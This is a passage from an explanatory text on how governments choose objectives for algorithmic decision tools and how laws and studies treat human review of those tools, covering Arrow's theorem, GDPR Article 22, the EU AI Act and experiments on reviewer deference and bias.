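An objective can be impartial between people without being neutral between values. All three formulas in the example give (10, 90) and (90, 10) the same score, so none of them favours Ben because of who he is. The AI Economist's taxes apply equally to any worker with a given income, and Koster's program treats the four seats at the table alike. This impartiality would stop a minister from favouring a cousin by name, but the minister could still pick the value of *ε* that suits people with the cousin's income.

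### Letting voters decide

The most familiar way to settle a disagreement about values is a vote, but voting methods have a well-known weakness. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning voters' rankings into one consistent collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters hold.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
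- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single voter always gets their way.

Suppose three equally large parties rank the tax policies. The first wants growth and ranks (10, 90) first, (30, 50) second and (38, 38) third. The second wants a compromise and ranks (30, 50) first, (38, 38) second and (10, 90) third. The third wants full equality but thinks a compromise is worse than either extreme, so it ranks (38, 38) first, (10, 90) second and (30, 50) third. Two of the three parties then prefer (10, 90) to (30, 50), two prefer (30, 50) to (38, 38), and two prefer (38, 38) to (10, 90), so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

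Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If parliament votes first between (10, 90) and (30, 50), and then between the winner and (38, 38), the final winner is (38, 38). But (10, 90) wins if parliament starts with (30, 50) and (38, 38), and (30, 50) wins if it starts with (38, 38) and (10, 90).

Arrow's theorem is less alarming in practice than *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests when it calls the theorem shocking for what it seems to imply about democracy. Arrow showed that no method can meet his conditions for every possible set of voters, which doesn't mean that majority preferences are usually circular. Koster and colleagues looked for circular majority preferences in their simulated tournament and found none. If every voter has a favourite point on a line from growth to equality and likes policies less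 the further they are from that point, a majority can rank the policies consistently. The third party above prevents this because its preferences don't fit on the line.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings. It doesn't apply to the sum of logarithms, which takes into account how much each person gains or loses. But then somebody has to decide how to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, which brings back the choice of *ε*.

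A designer who relies on voting still decides who votes, on which options, in what order and by what method, as Anthropic's staff did when they asked the public for rules for a chatbot. A legislature can take over most of those decisions. The best argument for voting is still that people who dislike the result can change it at the next election.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Rawls proposed a thought experiment that would remove self-interest from the choice. People choose the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, or what their ethnicity or idea of a good life will be. They can't argue for low taxes on people in their own position because they don't know what that position will be.

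This is a useful test of an objective because it exposes anything that only its beneficiaries would accept. But it doesn't single out one of the three policies. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst position, which means choosing (38, 38). The economist John Harsanyi thought that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected wellbeing. If wellbeing rises in proportion to income, (10, 90) is best, because its average income is 50, compared with 40 for (30, 50) and 38 for (38, 38). If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, (30, 50) is best.

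The disagreement is now about risk instead of fairness, and the designer still has to decide how cautious the people behind the veil of ignorance are and whether they know their odds of ending up in each position. The designer also has to decide who is behind the veil. An immigration policy could look very different if the people choosing it might turn out to be the applicants.

### Giving weight to several moral theories

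A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could weight each theory by how plausible it seems and choose the policy with the best weighted score. The theories measure different things, so the designer first has to put their scores on a common scale. One simple method is to give each theory's highest-ranked policy a 1 and its lowest-ranked policy a 0.

| Incomes (Ana, Ben) | Total income | Sum of logarithms | Worst-off | Average with equal weights |
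|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 90) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (30, 50) | 0.17 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| (38, 38) | 0 | 0.93 | 1 | **0.64** |

With equal weights, (38, 38) wins narrowly. If total income gets 40 percent of the weight and the others 30 percent each, (30, 50) wins by 0.581 to 0.578. Changing the scale can also change the winner. If an option instead scores two points for ranking first under a theory, one for second and none for third, (30, 50) wins with equal weights, by 4 points to 3.

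The method makes it hard for a policy that only one theory favours to win, which should reassure anyone who worries about an optimiser pursuing a single idea to extremes. If the other two theories share the remaining weight equally, for example, (10, 90) can't win on the first scale unless total income gets about 51 percent of the weight. But the designer chooses the theories, their weights and the scale, and a close decision can depend on any of them. If a government published only the final scores, a contested choice would look purely mathematical.

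### Fixed rights in place of maximisation

A government could forbid its software to do certain things to anyone, whatever the gain to others, instead of having it seek the best overall outcome. It might guarantee a minimum income, a hearing before someone's benefits stop, or freedom from searches based on nationality. Maximising the total gain could justify ruining a few hundred families if enough taxpayers each saved a little. A right to a hearing would protect each of those families without anyone having to put a value on their suffering.

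Rights also leave the designer less control than the other approaches do, because legislatures write most of them and courts interpret them. A person who thinks a program has violated a right can go to court, which is much easier than persuading a ministry that its *ε* should have been higher. Amsterdam's Participation Council made a rights-based argument against the city's welfare-fraud pilot.

Still, someone has to decide how strong each right is. A guaranteed income of 5 rules out none of Ana and Ben's policies, a guarantee of 20 rules out (10, 90), and a guarantee of 35 leaves only (38, 38). Rights can also conflict, for example when a family's right to privacy makes it harder to protect a child.

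Strict rights are difficult to build into software because predictions are uncertain. Suppose a court wanted never to jail a defendant who would have returned for trial. No tool predicts well enough to guarantee that, so the court would have to release everyone. If it accepts even a small risk of jailing such a defendant, it has to specify how small, and the defendant's right becomes a threshold like those designers set for risk scores.

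A right also gives no basis for choosing between policies that respect it. If everyone had a right to an income of at least 20, Ana and Ben's government would still have to decide between (30, 50) and (38, 38).

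## Laws that keep a human in the decision

Few citizens can check what a public tool is built to achieve, so legislators have usually required a person to take part in each decision as a simpler protection. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this requirement as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI. The European Union adopted its first rule of this kind in 1995, and the current version has applied since 2018.

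### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and where a law authorises the automation and protects the person's interests. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can use it to let software decide. Germany's law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and an official would have had no discretion. Under that rule, software could decide whether an applicant meets the fixed requirements for a certificate, but not whether a child is in danger.

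The word "solely" lets an office avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after consulting her score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain SCHUFA's calculation and SCHUFA could say it hadn't refused the loan.

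The same reasoning could cover a public authority whose officials nearly always follow a score, though the court didn't say how often they would have to follow it. Polish job centres would have been a clear case. From 2014 they used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that they did so in less than 1% of cases.

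The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives hiring, law enforcement and health care as examples, and the Act's list also includes decisions on public benefits and asylum. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. A public body that uses such a system must choose overseers with the training and authority to do this. The list doesn't mention public procurement, so a tool like the one Albania plans for tenders would probably escape these duties even inside the EU.

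None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028.

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected, let that person respond, and arrange for a human to intervene on request. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a clerk who approves everything wouldn't count as meaningful involvement. The main change is that the human can now intervene after the decision instead of before it. This saves officials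 from checking thousands of routine cases, but it protects only people who know they can object and have the energy to do so.

### Whether reviewers catch a tool's mistakes

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. Twenty of the 41 restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do the checking that human oversight policies expect, so the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because somebody is supposed to be watching it, and can blame that person when the tool goes wrong.

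Experimental results are more mixed on how readily people defer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked Dutch participants to act as a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

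| Experiment | Participants | When an algorithm gave the score | When human experts gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people overruled the score, although the researchers had told them it was 95 percent accurate. Participants didn't trust an algorithm more than an expert, and the civil servants trusted it less. The third experiment took place a month after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, which many participants mentioned. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference in trust between the algorithm and the expert was too small to be reliable.

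The second and third experiments also tested whether people are more likely to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. In the second experiment, participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch name. This would be worrying for any law that relies on human reviewers, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. It also came mostly from participants who had human advice (12.9 against 6.2 percent), while those who had an algorithm's advice dismissed her at similar rates under either name (11.6 against 10.6 percent). The civil servants dismissed the teacher less often when she had a Moroccan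 name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, though some may have answered as they thought they should.

Each participant made one decision, with the contradictory evidence next to the score. Real reviewers often have little evidence besides the score, and a biased tool can influence them even if they don't defer to it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. For each pair of real people, the professionals chose which one to hire for an arithmetic task or lend money to, and they earned more if that person did well. Some had no AI, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some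 had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed both AIs equally, so the warning made no difference. They didn't follow either one very closely, picking the recommended person only about 55 percent of the time even when the AI's grades clearly favoured that person. Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, and with the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Even advice with a small influence on each decision can have this effect if it favours the same group every time.

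These professionals were not officials, and their pay rewarded them for choosing good performers, not for being fair. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A civil servant could well put their ministry's interests first too. The Joint Research Centre concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone doesn't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

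### Reviewers in real offices

Experienced staff can be harder to sway than participants in an experiment. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a trial during a real admissions round at a selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well but gave 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a ten-point scale. For each application, admissions officers saw a randomly chosen model's score. If the officers relied on the scores, applicants whose higher score was shown should have done better.

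Showing admissions officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The true effect could therefore be zero or as high as about 1 point, a quarter of these applicants' roughly 4 percent chance of getting in. Lee and colleagues see the result as evidence that professional judgment can limit the effect of arbitrary differences between models. But the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. Officials who have little information and five minutes for each case may rely on a score much more. If staff ignore the score altogether, the office gets none of the consistency it bought the tool for.

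How often officials depart from a rule can depend on circumstances unrelated to the person whose case they are deciding. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied caseworkers in St. Louis who place homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer, more stable transitional housing. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Overrides towards a type of housing rose when places there had just become free. They were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though the researchers acknowledge that staffing and intake schedules might explain this calendar pattern. A law can guarantee every applicant a human reviewer, but the reviewer's power to override is a weak safeguard when there is no suitable housing to offer.

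Reviewers may also change as they get used to a tool. Of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed, only 51 dealt with this problem. They split a tool's overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

The immediate effect is how the tool changes a person's decisions when they first use it, and the habituation effect is how long use changes that effect. Suppose a warning at first saves officials from 4 wrong decisions in every 100. After a year they have stopped reading the files carefully, which causes 6 new mistakes in every 100. The tool now leads to 2 more wrong decisions in every 100 than if officials had never had it, although a trial in the first week would have shown a clear benefit. Wang and Baiocchi also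 propose measuring how officials perform if the tool is taken away, since they may have lost the skill to decide without it.

Practice doesn't necessarily make reviewers better at spotting bad advice either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article recommends that the law require tests of whether oversight works. This seems better than assuming it does, since Allegheny's screeners often corrected their tool, while most bail judges who overruled theirs made worse decisions.

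### Why single cases don't reveal the objective

A reviewer's job is to check whether the tool is right about a particular person, so even a perfect reviewer would leave the tool's objective unchanged. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and live further from work, traffic will make them late more often, and the software will mark them down even if they do the job better than anyone else. A reviewer who checked the predictions one by one would find them accurate, because the fault is in the employer's definition of a good employee, which doesn't appear in any individual's file.

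Reviewers also see only some of the software's decisions. If software picks 50 of 1,000 benefit claims for investigation, an official who checks those 50 may clear the innocent ones. But the official never sees the other 950, so can't notice that the software flags people who fill in forms badly while it misses a landlord with a hidden income. Similarly, nobody asked doctors at the American hospital to reconsider very ill patients whose low costs had kept their scores down.

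An official who did notice the pattern would usually have no power to change it. Article 14 lets an overseer disregard an output or stop the system, but not demand that it predict something else. A screener in Allegheny can decide that one family doesn't need a visit, but only the department can choose to predict an outcome other than removal from home.

### Controls that reach the objective

Green wants to replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any proposed human review will work. It could use the algorithm only after the public had seen this justification and a democratic body had approved it. Governments have already tried several parts of this idea separately.

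In 2018 Austria's employment service published the purpose of a scoring model and some of its weights. The model estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, so that the service could spend most of its training money on people with middling chances. The published formula deducted points for being a woman, being over 50 and, for women only, having caring responsibilities. Defenders said that the weights described a discriminatory labour market. Because the formula was public, critics could challenge its objective by arguing that a public service shouldn't ration help on that basis. In 2020 the data protection authority halted the planned national launch, mainly because the model lacked a proper legal basis, and the dispute has been in the courts since. In December 2023 Austria's highest administrative court applied the SCHUFA reasoning to the model, so having an adviser present might not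 be enough to keep it outside Article 22.

Registers of algorithms should make such information easy to find, and the AI Act will require public authorities to register most of their high-risk systems in an EU database. But registers help only if they are kept up to date. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still contained outdated claims about the model's fairness nearly two years after the city had abandoned it.

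Impact assessments come earlier, when officials can still change the design. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they first use it. Amsterdam's assessment of Smart Check led the city to repair the model, but benefit recipients objected to the system's purpose, and the internal reviewers and consultants who approved the project didn't share that objection. By the time an agency assesses its own plan, it has usually decided on the purpose.

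A legislature has less reason to take a decision tool's purpose for granted. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to specify which data job centres could use to profile the unemployed. Poland abolished the profiling the following year. Clerks could have overruled it in individual cases, but in five years they rarely had. Legislative approval makes clear whom voters should blame for a tool's objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the objective is good. The Dutch parliament, for example, had backed the hard line on benefit fraud.

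Independent audits have the best record of changing what a tool predicts. An audit of the American hospital software led its manufacturer to try predicting a different outcome, but the audit depended on rare access to the data and on the company's goodwill. A law could require such access. The AI Act mostly doesn't require it, because it lets the developers of most high-risk public systems check their own compliance.

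A right to reasons lets the person affected start the process. In Houston, a school district used scores from a private company's secret formula to judge teachers, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district then agreed not to dismiss anyone on the basis of a score that the teacher couldn't verify. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that an automated system actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula alone is not enough. This right affects the system's objective only indirectly, since an authority can explain an unfair rule clearly and keep applying it. But the explanation gives a newspaper, a court or a member of parliament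 something specific to object to.

### When review brings human bias back

Supporters of the tools have a serious objection to all mandatory review. If officials are biased and a government buys software to correct this, a law that gives officials the final decision restores the bias. In one American city, judges' overrides of their tool increased misconduct by released defendants, and most of those judges were also less fair by race than the tool.

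Whether review makes things worse depends on which of the two is more biased. Suppose officials follow the tool in a share *f* of cases and decide for themselves in the rest. Let *t* be the gap between two groups that the tool would produce alone, and *h* the gap that officials would produce alone. If *f* is the same for both groups, the combined gap is

*f* × *t* + (1 − *f*) × *h*.

If *f* is one half and officials have a gap of 10 percentage points, their review raises a tool's gap from 4 points to 7. If the tool's gap is 10 points and the officials' is 4, review lowers the tool's gap to 7. Allegheny resembled the second case, because its screeners' racial gap was smaller than the tool's. A legislature that requires review for every tool, or for none, will therefore make the wrong choice for some of them.

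Keeping a human in the decision can lead to biased outcomes even when the tool is fair, if officials overrule it more readily for one group. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 white defendants and 80 of every 100 Black defendants. Judges reject 5 percent of these recommendations for white defendants and 15 percent for Black defendants. They then release 76 white defendants and 68 Black defendants, and the overrides account for the whole 8-point gap. Judges in Kentucky departed from lenient recommendations in roughly this way, though not with these numbers.

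The objection is weaker where the tool was trained on officials' past decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on its staff's earlier choices. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the staff had done. Removing human review from such a system wouldn't remove human bias, because the program would keep repeating the staff's bias after those staff had left.

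One compromise is to let software grant a benefit or a release on its own, and to require an official's agreement only for decisions that harm someone. An official would still have to approve jailing or investigating a person, but a prejudiced official couldn't block a favourable decision. The official could still be biased in choosing whom to spare. Publishing how often staff overrule the tool for each group could reveal this bias, but neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to do so.
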